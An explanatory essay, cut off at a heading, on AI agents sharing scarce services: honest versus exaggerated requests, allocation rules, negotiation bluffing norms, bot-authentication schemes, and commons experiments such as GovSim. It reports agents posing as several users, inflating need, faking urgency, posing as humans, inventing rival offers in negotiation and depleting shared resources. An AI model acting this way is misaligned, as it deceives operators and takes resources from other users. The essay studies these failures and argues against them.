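An agent that opens extra accounts to get around a limit makes the operator believe that several customers are asking when there is only one. An agent can also deceive others by overstating what a job needs, marking routine work as urgent, posing as a human, or misleading a rival in a negotiation. In each case, someone decides who gets what based on false information.

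If a principal doesn't want other users to know their deadline, budget or name, the agent can withhold this information without deceiving anyone, but it has to accept the consequences. For example, if a form asks for the deadline, the agent should leave the field blank and take ordinary priority.

| | Dishonest | Honest, and still private |
|---|---|---|
| Need | "This job needs 900 requests a minute," when it needs 300 | "I can use up to 300 a minute" |
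| Priority | "Urgent," for a backup that can run at any time tonight | "Normal priority," with no deadline given |
| Identity | "I'm Anna, a customer," from an agent or from a second account for the same job | "I'm an AI agent acting for a customer" |
| Negotiation | "Another supplier has offered me $80," when none has | "I don't discuss my budget. Would you take $80?" |

### How the allocation rule rewards lying

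Suppose three users share a service that accepts 600 requests a minute, and each needs 300. If the operator divides the supply in proportion to claims, honest users get 200 each. If one user falsely claims 900, that user gets 360 and the others get 120 each. The first user can only use 300, so 60 requests a minute go to waste while the other two are each 180 short. If the first user claimed 600 instead, they would get exactly the 300 they need and the others would get 150 each.

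The other two have the same reason to lie. If all three claim 900, each gets 200 again, so nobody gains. But the operator can no longer learn anything from the claims, and a user whose need really triples has no believable way to say so.

Max-min fairness removes this temptation by raising everyone's allocation together until each user has what they asked for. The three users get 200 each, and one who claims 900 still gets 200. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if no user can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Max-min is strategy-proof when users report only their needs, while division in proportion to claims is not.

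Max-min does not protect against false identities. If one of the three poses as two users who each need 300, the operator divides 600 by four and gives each apparent user 150. The liar's total rises from 200 to 300, and the two honest users drop to 150 each. Proportional division is vulnerable to exaggerated claims but not to this kind of splitting, since a user who splits a claim of 300 into two claims of 150 still gets 200 in total. An operator that uses max-min can therefore ignore exaggerated needs, but it has to know how many users there really are.

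False urgency works much like a false identity. If the operator gives urgent work double weight, a user who marks routine work as urgent gets 300 and the others get 150 each. Once everyone does it, they all get 200 again and the label means nothing, as happened at curl. The operator can discourage this by letting each user mark only, say, one request in ten as urgent. An agent that uses up its allowance on nightly backups then can't mark a request as urgent when something breaks.

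How much an agent gains by lying about its need depends on how scarce the resource is. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) examines how much a planner loses by wrongly assuming that users report their demands honestly. The loss is largest when the resource is moderately scarce. When the resource is plentiful, users get everything they ask for and gain little by lying.

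Language models' honesty also depends on the allocation rule. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents submitted their preferences and a fixed procedure matched them with partners. They mostly told the truth under two strategy-proof procedures, one of which lets participants choose in a random order. Under two procedures that aren't strategy-proof, some agents misreported to get a better match. Under EADA, the more complicated of these two, misreporting often left the agent worse off, so some agents could see that lying might help them but couldn't work out which lie to tell.

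Operators should therefore prefer rules under which agents lose nothing by being honest. Even if the operator has chosen a worse rule, the agent has no excuse for lying, because claiming 900 requests a minute takes 80 from each of the other two users.

### Lawyers' rules for negotiation

Agents may also bargain with each other directly, for instance over who gets a computing cluster tonight. Lawyers face a similar problem when they negotiate for clients. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids them from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person, as PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* explains. Under the official commentary, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as material facts. Another comment, quoted in course materials from the University of Texas School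 of Law, requires lawyers to be truthful but generally doesn't require them to tell the other side relevant facts. Todd, in an ethics column for the District of Columbia Bar, writes that the rule "permits a degree of guile."

Suppose a principal would pay up to $100 for an hour on the cluster. By the lawyers' standard, the agent could probably say that its principal would pay at most $70, but it couldn't claim to have a $70 offer from another cluster unless it had one.

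A stricter standard would bar both statements. The agent would say nothing false, even about its own limit, and wouldn't use true statements to create a false impression. It could still open at $70, keep the $100 private, turn down offers and walk away. Anthropic's constitution is closer to this standard, since it asks Claude to be honest with the other party.

The case for the lawyers' standard is that experienced negotiators expect some bluffing and discount it, so a false bottom line deceives few of them. A principal whose agent can't bluff may also pay more than a rival whose agent can. Strict honesty can also reveal the agent's limit. If the agent says "$90 is above our limit" whenever that is true and stays silent whenever it isn't, the seller can infer from its silence that the limit is at least $90. The agent can prevent this by always refusing to discuss its limit.

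One reason for the stricter standard is that a convention allowing bluffing protects only people who know about it. An agent may be dealing with a first-time seller, or with another agent that takes its words literally. Lawyers also risk losing their licences if they go too far, a deterrent that agents don't face. Finally, a lawyer's bluff affects one deal, but if a widely used model bluffs, people will learn to distrust every copy of it, including the one that truthfully says a hospital needs the cluster tonight.

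The stricter standard is the better default. It will cost the principal money in some deals, but the agent can still keep the principal's limit private, and bluffs are mostly meant to protect that limit. The choice of standard hardly matters when an agent asks an operator for resources, because the number of requests a job needs is a fact. An agent that claims 900 when it needs 300 breaks the lawyers' rule too.

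### Do language models lie to win?

Some models break even the looser standard. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared how several OpenAI models and people bargain, and found that some models, most often o4-mini, invented alternative offers to pressure the other side. The models also missed honest ways to get a better deal. Listening and asking about the other side's concerns made up 30% of the human strategies and under 5% of any model's.

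*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) ran a cleaner test of honesty. Two language models, a buyer and a seller, bargained in text over goods such as a kilogram of rice, and neither had all the facts. A separate model with all the facts scored how honest each side was and how easily it believed the other. Training the agents to get better deals made them better at bargaining and less honest.

Two other experiments varied whether the instructions allowed lying. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing through bids had a deception rate above 0.84 even when their instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive made the bids more densely deceptive (from 0.64 to 0.78 for GPT-5) but didn't help the agents win. In bidding over several turns, the stronger models without built-in reasoning won more often when the instructions didn't mention deception (0.80) than when they permitted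 it (0.66).

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) used a sustainability game in which agents could attack each other. Each agent announced its next action, and the researchers compared the announcement with what it did. The announcements were false 44% of the time when agents had no permission to lie and 65% of the time when they did. Most of the increase came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34%. The count probably overstates lying, because it includes agents that changed their minds between turns.

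None of these four experiments had agents ask an operator for capacity. GPT-5 and o4-mini are also both more than a year old, and current models may lie less. But the results suggest that leaving deception out of the instructions isn't enough for a developer to get honesty, and that a principal who allows lying may gain nothing from it.

An easy safeguard is to have ordinary code, instead of the language model, fill in the need on a resource request form. The code can calculate that figure from the number of requests left and the time until the deadline. It can also set the priority label, using a rule that the principal approved in advance.

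### Signing requests

A website that wants to know which agent is visiting usually looks at the User-Agent header, a line of text that names the software. Any program can copy that line. Network addresses are harder to fake, but many agents rent theirs from cloud platforms, so an address may not show who is using it. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing a more reliable method. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe it in a draft standard:

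1. The agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site can apply a rate limit to that address, or allow or block it.

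A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the request, but not who runs the agent or whether they mean well. A provider can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the system for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

Even honest agents have little reason to sign their requests if sites block the agents they recognise and let disguised ones through. The draft leaves blocking decisions to each site, but it notes that most requests carry no signature, so a missing one isn't evidence that the sender is hiding something.

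The group's charter, on the IETF page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers AI agents that act for users but excludes authenticating the users themselves. The group planned to submit its main specification for approval by April 2026, but the specification was still a working draft in September.

The signature identifies the agent's provider, so a site can learn that a request comes from Meta's agent, Muse, but not which Muse user sent it. If the site treats each signature as one user, everyone who uses Muse has to split a single share. If one of them misbehaves, blocking the signature blocks them all. A provider can have each signature cover fewer people. Cloudflare describes a plan for customers of AgentCore, a service that runs browsers for agents, to sign their own requests so that sites can tell those customers apart. The signatures still wouldn't identify the people using each customer's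 agent.

Giving every person a key would solve the counting problem, but sites could then compare records and follow one person's agent from a pharmacy to a bank to a newspaper. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) calls extending the signatures to individual users "an unacceptable privacy risk". Meunier and Major also warn against tying a key to a particular person, and suggest that it represent a company or a role.

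### Cloudflare's hashed user identifier

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that agents act for millions of people but leave sites unable to see who those people are. Cloudflare proposed a partial answer in November 2026. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), a site can now use a Hashed User ID to act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

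Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* how the identifier works. When someone logs in to a site, Cloudflare uses a cryptographic function to turn the username into a code. The same username always produces the same code on a given site but a different code on other sites, so two sites can't use the codes to match their visitors. Cloudflare says it doesn't log or store the username as part of the service.

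With this code, a site could limit one account's requests whichever agent or network address they come from. This only works when the agent logs in, and a person with two accounts gets two codes, so they can still pose as two users. Lee argues, though, that creating believable accounts takes much more effort than switching addresses.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest here because it sells protection against bots. The day before its November paper, it announced new controls for site owners in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). Lee's announcement offers Hashed User IDs to enterprise customers of its bot management product, free only until Cloudflare releases a fraud prevention product. One of the two people writing the IETF draft works for Cloudflare. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signed requests are the right foundation but objects that Cloudflare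 has made itself "the arbiter and on-ramp". Rijo notes that the November paper predicts agent traffic may soon overtake human browsing but gives no figure for current agent traffic. Rijo also notes that Cloudflare hasn't named the members of the coalition it announced to take agent identity to standards bodies.

These interests are a good reason to separate the open standard from the product. Under the IETF draft, any site can check a signature without going through Cloudflare. Only Cloudflare's customers can use its hashed identifiers.

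### Rate limits without names

A site can limit how much each user takes without identifying them, as long as it can check that each request comes from someone who hasn't used up their allowance. Cloudflare's 2025 post explains how a protocol called Privacy Pass can do this for agents. The user logs in with the company that runs their agent, which lets them collect, for example, 100 tokens an hour. The agent uses one token for each request, and the site rejects any token that has already been used. The issuer signs each token without being able to read it, so neither the issuer nor the site can tell whose token it is.

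The drawback is that a site can't stop an abusive user from using their remaining tokens. In a newer design, the agent presents a credential with a hidden counter, and after each request the site replaces it with one that has a lower count. The site should then be able to cut off a user by not issuing the next credential.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies the idea to bots in general. An organisation trusted by sites vets each bot, and a site learns only that a request came from one of the vetted bots. The site can limit how often each bot sends requests, but it can't keep a list of banned bots or check what a particular bot did. Rescorla and Barnes describe their draft as early work without significant security analysis.

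Rescorla and Barnes also acknowledge that if registration is cheap, one bot can get several credentials. In the example with three users, a second credential would again raise one user's total from 200 to 300. Credentials therefore have to be scarce, and every way of making them scarce excludes someone. They mention charging $100 as one possible condition. Like a fee for messages, this would exclude some honest users, but a company that could use the extra share all year would easily pay it.

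Apple's Private Access Tokens instead require the manufacturer to vouch for the user's device. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) credits them with protecting privacy and showing that rate limits work, but objects that they tie people to Apple's rules about acceptable software. Until there is a better way to keep credentials scarce, sites will have to rely partly on agents using one credential for each principal, even when a second would be free.

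## What language-model agents do in shared-resource experiments

Site operators who rely on agents to restrain themselves need to know how much restraint agents show without enforcement. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by giving groups of language models a simulated resource to share. Most of the early groups used up the resource almost immediately. Some newer models can sustain a plentiful resource but often deplete a scarce one, and their instructions strongly affect the outcome.

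### The GovSim lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known of these tests, GovSim, in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running the same model, fish a lake for up to 12 months. The lake starts full, with 100 tons of fish. Each month goes like this:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and all five catches happen at the same time.
2. The agents learn what each of them caught and discuss it in ordinary language.
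3. The remaining fish double, up to the maximum of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again.

In two other versions with the same arithmetic, the agents graze sheep on a pasture or run factories that pollute a river. The researchers worded the instructions to explain the rules without encouraging cooperation or greed.

A full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. That leaves 40 tons, which grow back to 80. The group can now take only 40 tons a month without shrinking the stock further, so each agent's sustainable share falls from 10 tons to 8. To refill the lake, the group could catch only 30 tons the next month, or 6 each. The greedy agent would then be 6 tons ahead, while the other four would have lost 16 tons between them. If all five agents take 20 tons,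 the lake is empty after one month.

Piatti and colleagues score each group on several measures:

- Survival rate is the percentage of runs in which the resource lasts all 12 months.
- Efficiency is the total catch as a percentage of 600 tons, which is what the group would get by taking 50 every month.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For *n* agents with total catches *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, it equals 1 − Σ|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*n* × Σ*R*ᵢ), where the first sum covers every pair of agents in both orders.
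- Over-usage is the percentage of individual catches that exceed an equal share of the sustainable limit.

In the month with one greedy agent, the differences add up to 80 and the denominator is 2 × 5 × 60 = 600, so equality is 1 − 80/600, or 87%. One catch in five was too big, so over-usage is 20%. Equality alone can mislead, because five agents that each take 20 tons and empty the lake score 100% on it, though their efficiency is only 17%.

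### How the models of 2024 did

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each version. These models got through the full 12 months at least once:

| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived | Efficiency | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 55.0% | 10.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 48.8% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 52.0% | 15.7% |
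| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 30.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 26.2% | 27.1% |

The other eight models in the main comparison never made the resource last the year, and most used it up in the first month. Agents that did so had no chance to agree on a limit, because the first harvest comes before the first discussion.

Discussion helped groups that survived long enough to talk. When Piatti and colleagues prevented discussion for the four models with survival rates above 10%, the agents overused the resource by 22% compared with groups that could talk. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Some were too cautious, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which tended to argue for smaller catches than were needed to sustain the fish population.

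The researchers also tested whether a cooperative group could cope with a greedy agent. Four copies of GPT-4o shared the resource for three months before a fifth joined. The newcomer hadn't seen the earlier discussions and was told to maximise its own profit without caring about the others. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and equality from 94% to 72%. The fall in survival is a difference of only three runs out of 15, so its exact size is uncertain. The group could defend itself only by persuasion, which often wasn't enough. In one run that went well, the newcomer caught a lot at first and then cut back after talking with the others.

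Piatti and colleagues had a much larger effect when they applied universalization by adding a sentence to each agent's memory. They told the agent that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, groups survived four months longer, each agent gathered 29 more units, and efficiency rose by 24%. However, the sentence also gave the sustainable limit as a number, so an agent that couldn't work out that 10 tons was safe could read it there instead.

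### What three replications found

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake version with three runs per model. The models also tested in the original study passed or failed as before. With GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, the fish stock lasted 12 months in every run, while with the smaller ones it collapsed within two. But the GPT-4o agents underused the lake, each catching only 71 of a possible 120 tons.

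Among the newer models tested, DeepSeek-V3 came close to the maximum catch of 120 tons per agent, with 119. GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month, but with the universalization sentence they lasted all 12 months and caught the full 120 tons each. The sentence also helped groups of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B agents, which had collapsed early without it, last all 12 months. Groups using two Llama-2 models still collapsed in the first month.

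Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) also confirmed in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* that larger models did better. They added models trained to reason at length before answering, which outperformed general-purpose models of similar size.

In the next replication, *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model, could sustain the resource, which contradicts the claim that only the largest models succeed. They confirmed that the universalization sentence helps, but attributed most of the benefit to the number in it. Prompts with explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

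A developer should give an agent a numerical limit when one is available. "Send at most 40 requests a minute" will probably work better than "consider what would happen if everyone did this". The number may matter less for newer models, which van Erven and colleagues found depended less on explicit limits than older models did.

Users of real services run different models, so Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini agents. The last column of the table shows the stock at the start of the second month if each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons in the first month and each DeepSeek-V3 agent takes 10.

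| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months survived | Stock in month two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | All | 12.0 | 100 |
| 4 | 1 | All | 12.0 | 80 |
| 3 | 2 | One in three | 6.3 | 60 |
| 2 | 3 | None | 1.0 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | None | 1.3 | 20 |
| 0 | 5 | None | 1.0 | 0 |

When a GPT-4o-mini agent was in the minority, it usually agreed to catch less once the others had explained the problem. One such agent said it had taken 20 tons to get ahead and would stick to 10 if everyone else did. When the group had three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, too few fish remained by the time the discussion began. Adding even one GPT-4o-mini to four copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which always lasted the year on their own, cut their average survival to less than four months.

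Giving the instructions in Japanese made little difference to survival. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 and GPT-4o-mini lasted one. But DeepSeek-V3 was less efficient, catching 86 tons per agent instead of 119.

Nearly all the models succeeded in a version with the same mathematical structure but a different story, in which housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their house unlivable. These included GPT-4o-mini and others that had emptied the lake. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models are more careful about avoiding losses than about securing gains, and note that the agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as people do with chores. The models could also have succeeded without any such care, because an agent that just picks a large number removes a lot of rubbish, even though the same habit empties the lake.

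### Four copies sharing an energy reserve

GovSim's agents can talk to each other and see what each one took. Agents using a public service usually can't do either, so the electricity reserve that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built is closer to their situation. They ran it with four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

Each agent manages an electricity user that has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. The agent can store the daytime surplus in its own battery or give some to the shared reserve. At night it can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand and ask the reserve for whatever its battery can't cover. If the reserve runs short, every request is cut by the same proportion and expensive grid power covers the rest.

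An agent that stores its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four together need 11 kWh. With *S* kWh in the reserve and a capacity of *K*, the daily refill is

*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

where *r* is the refill rate. The refill is largest when the reserve is half full, and it stops altogether when the reserve is empty. The researchers changed *r* so that this peak refill was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. The group's need was then 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the peak.

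The study's main measure is the reserve gap. This is how far below half full the reserve ends each night, as a fraction of the half-full level, averaged over 24 rounds. Nights that end at or above half full count as zero. If the half-full level is 30 kWh and the reserve ends every night at 15 kWh, the gap is 0.5. The table gives the average gap over ten runs.

| Need divided by peak refill | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
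|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy until need exceeded the peak refill, then ran it down. When need was 1.2 times the peak refill, the reserve effectively ran out in 29 of 30 runs. This hurt the agents themselves, because at least 93% of their expensive grid power use came in the second half of the run.

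The agents could have avoided this with fairly small cuts in electricity use. At a ratio of 1.2, the group needed 1.83 kWh more than the peak refill, which is less than half a kWh per agent, and each could switch off 3 kWh. In the researchers' calculations, a planner that chose one policy for all four agents and valued everyone's electricity supply over time had a reserve gap of zero at all four ratios.

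### Whether the instruction explains the depletion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each agent to protect its own "operational continuity", meaning its own electricity supply, throughout the run. They also warned it that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower future capacity for everyone, including itself, but they never told it to cooperate. The agents may have drained the reserve because they were told to look after themselves.

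The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that followed it well would have protected the reserve. The researchers calculated what four self-interested users would do, depending on how much they cared about later rounds. These users kept the reserve healthy at every ratio when each round counted 95% as much as the one before, but ran it down when each counted only 90% as much. The gaps were then 0.356 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.582 at 1.2. The models produced similar gaps, so as a group they acted like impatient, selfish users. The researchers don't claim to know why. Poor planning, misunderstanding how the reserve refills and failing to coordinate could all have the same result.

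They treat the runs with enough electricity as evidence that their prompt doesn't make agents drain the reserve regardless of conditions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the rules cap each request at the agent's unmet need. At a ratio of 0.8, agents that store their surplus and request everything they are allowed still stay within the peak refill, so those runs didn't require any restraint.

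A higher reasoning setting didn't reliably help. At a ratio of 1.2, it cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't shrink GPT's or Grok's. The study used only one instruction, so isolating its effect would require running the same game with a different instruction, such as to protect the supply of all four users.

### Strategies written under two instructions

Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, including the forest game and the public goods game. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half asked for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested". Each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude in each game, 9,216 in total across the three models.

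Because the strategies are code, the researchers could run them in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 without calling a model every round. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and the players can't communicate. They see only how many others showed restraint in the previous round and, in the forest game, how much forest remains.

The instruction clearly changed how the strategies played. The researchers checked each strategy's response to every possible sequence of play in a short four-player game. In the forest game, collective strategies showed restraint more often than selfish ones for all three models: 67% of the time versus 15% for GPT, 51% versus 28% for Claude, and 33% versus 12% for Gemini.

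The exact word also mattered in the forest game, where all three models' strategies for "collective" were closer to the selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A user who asks for a "collective" approach may not get the restraint they wanted.

Collective strategies did not always produce high welfare in large groups. Willis and colleagues measured welfare on a scale from 0% (the group's lowest possible total payoff) to 100% (the highest). In the forest game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 they reached only about 50% even when every player had a collective strategy. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies kept welfare high at every group size, as long as all the players used them.

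### When users copy whoever does best

People who deploy agents can change the agents' settings after seeing how well someone else's agent did. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who did this. Each user started with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes, and played four games in every generation. Users then compared results with another user chosen at random, and could switch to that user's model and attitude. The chance of switching was 50% when both had done equally well, and rose to 73% when the other user had outscored them by the most the game allowed. Users also occasionally changed a setting at random.

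After 2,000 generations, the outcome depended heavily on group size:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |

In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.

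As in the public goods game, one player's greed does less damage in a larger group. Cutting intensively always doubles a player's harvest for that round, but it removes an extra 12.5% of the forest in a group of four and only 0.8% in a group of 64. In the large group, the greedy player does better than their restrained neighbours, and other users copy them.

Restraint is also more likely to spread when groups are small. If half of all users have the collective attitude and groups form at random, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users, but a group of 64 almost never will. The users in these all-collective groups keep their forest healthy, so they earn well and others copy them.

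Small groups did well even when most users had agents with selfish instructions. When the researchers made users more likely to copy whoever earned more, the share of collective users in the forest game fell to about 11%, but welfare in groups of four rose to 94%. By then 87% of users had Gemini with a selfish instruction, and their agents still conserved the forest. In groups of 64, the same change cut welfare to 8%.

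The 15% figure comes from a simulation in which users care only about payoffs and can switch models freely, and their agents can't talk or make agreements, so it isn't a forecast for any real service. Large groups did badly in every test, regardless of how often users played or how readily they copied each other.

### Newer models and a shrinking lake

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a modified GovSim lake simulation with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a month. If an agent can't cover that from its catch and savings, it drops out permanently.

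In the easiest version, the lake can supply 50 units of fish a month and the agents need only 35. Even with this surplus, agents that could talk but not make binding rules reached the end without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs. At least one agent reached the end in 72.5%. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3%, because the original game had no starvation.

Rehm then made the lake shrink during the game until it could supply only 32.5 units a month. A group could still feed everyone if it saved enough in the good early months to cover the bad later ones. Only 5% of groups did. In the harshest version, the supply fell to 28 units and fishing alone could not feed all five agents. No group without binding rules kept everyone fed, and at least one agent reached the end in only 20% of runs.

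None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a GovSim study from August 2026, still used GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, and the models in Johnson's access experiment were far smaller. Cost is one reason, because in a single GovSim run five agents make decisions and hold discussions for up to 12 simulated months. Willis and colleagues queried a model only to write the strategies, but they still used low reasoning effort to save money.

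The failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often today's best models would destroy a shared resource. Those models can solve far harder problems than working out a sustainable catch, so they are unlikely to empty a lake by miscalculating. They might still empty it if their instructions favour taking more.

### Poor foresight or selfish instructions

The experiments offer evidence that agents overuse shared resources both because they can't see the consequences and because they are pursuing selfish instructions. Better models should solve much of the first problem, but a better model with a selfish instruction may only take resources more effectively.

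Piatti and colleagues favour poor foresight as the explanation for failures in GovSim. On separate test questions, no model chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time when it had to choose one on its own. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, a 2026 study of agents with unequal power, also attributes most GovSim failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. But a correlation across models can't establish that poor foresight is the cause, because models that are better at arithmetic also tend to be better at following instructions and negotiating.

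The universalization sentence is better evidence because it gave the agents information without changing their goals. With it, GPT-4o-mini went from destroying the lake in a month to managing it perfectly for a year. An agent trying to take as much as possible would have had no reason to use the number in the sentence. However, the sentence may also have helped by giving all five agents the same figure to settle on before they talked.

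The main evidence that selfish instructions reduce restraint comes from Willis and colleagues, who kept the model and the game the same and changed only the attitude they asked for. All three models showed much less restraint in the forest game when asked to be selfish. The greedy newcomer in GovSim is similar evidence, since it was another copy of GPT-4o with a different goal.

Still, agents can overuse a resource without a selfish instruction and preserve it with one. Most of the 2024 models destroyed GovSim's resources under neutral instructions. Gemini's selfish strategies preserved the forest in groups of four, and the calculated selfish users preserved the energy reserve when they gave enough weight to later rounds.

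Some failures may be coordination problems. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts in GovSim, without discussion or the universalization sentence. The first had each agent predict what the others would do and respond to that. The second had each agent work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, then take its own part. Total gain was 207 with the first prompt and 400 with the second. This suggests that copies of one model can settle on a division without talking. But the second prompt also treats the agents as a team with work to divide, so it may have made them less selfish as well as better coordinated.

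Poor foresight probably explains most of the first-month collapses in GovSim, where the instructions were neutral and a single number could prevent them. It explains less about large groups. A selfish agent among 64 can foresee that the forest will be ruined and still gain by cutting more, because its restraint would hardly delay the ruin. A rate-limited service with many anonymous users is much more like that forest than like a lake with five fishers who can talk. Developers of agents that will use such a service shouldn't expect a more capable model to show restraint if the instructions say only to get the job done as fast as possible.

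## Agreements, reputation and sanctions against greedy agents

When an agent holds back on a crowded service, a greedy agent can take what it leaves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, concludes from this that voluntary restraint doesn't protect a shared resource. Agents that ignore the resource's limits quickly extract more than those that respect them, and repeated competition rewards whoever extracts more. The framework recommends that the shared environment itself enforce limits through prices, quotas or rationing, and slow or pause all agents when total use gets too high.

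The prisoner's dilemma shows how greedy agents can displace cooperative ones. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose half of a large population always cooperates, the other half always defects, and they meet at random. Cooperators then average 1 and defectors average 2. Defectors stay 1 ahead whatever the proportions, so if users keep switching to the agent that earns more, the cooperators disappear and everyone gets 1.

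The simulations by Willis and colleagues partly support the objection, because copying whoever did best in the forest game led to poor results in large groups but not in groups of four. Restraint may also do the principal very little harm, as in the overnight job. The objection is therefore stronger as a warning about the resource than as a reason for any one agent to be greedy. It also assumes fixed payoffs, which agreements between users can change.

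### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues tested several such arrangements in CoopEval. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game about trusting a partner with an investment, and a game in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other.

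When the models played each game only once, nearly all of them defected nearly every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, though it mostly free-rode in the public goods game. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, so defecting was the correct answer. Tewolde and colleagues then added four remedies that all leave players free to defect.

With **repetition**, the same players meet again, and each round has an 80% chance of leading to another. If a single defection ends the partner's cooperation for good, cooperating throughout earns 10 on average, compared with 7 for defecting from the first round. Cooperating does at least as well as defecting when the chance of another round is at least one half.

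With **reputation**, partners change every round, but each player sees the other's recent record. A player that defects gains 1 in that round but may lose the cooperation of later partners who see its record. A player that defected against a known cheat looks the same as one that exploited a cooperator, so Tewolde and colleagues tested one version that showed only the partner's own games and another that also showed the histories of the partner's earlier partners.

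A **mediator** plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone can read in advance. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting independently earns 1. If the other player defects independently, delegating and defecting both earn 1, so delegating is never the worse choice. If the mediator instead cooperated on behalf of a lone delegator, the other player could defect and earn 3.

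A **contract** attaches payments to actions. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays 2 to the other player. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| Your choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

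With the contract, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 is enough, because a player gains 1 by defecting.

In CoopEval, the models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

### What the models did with the remedies

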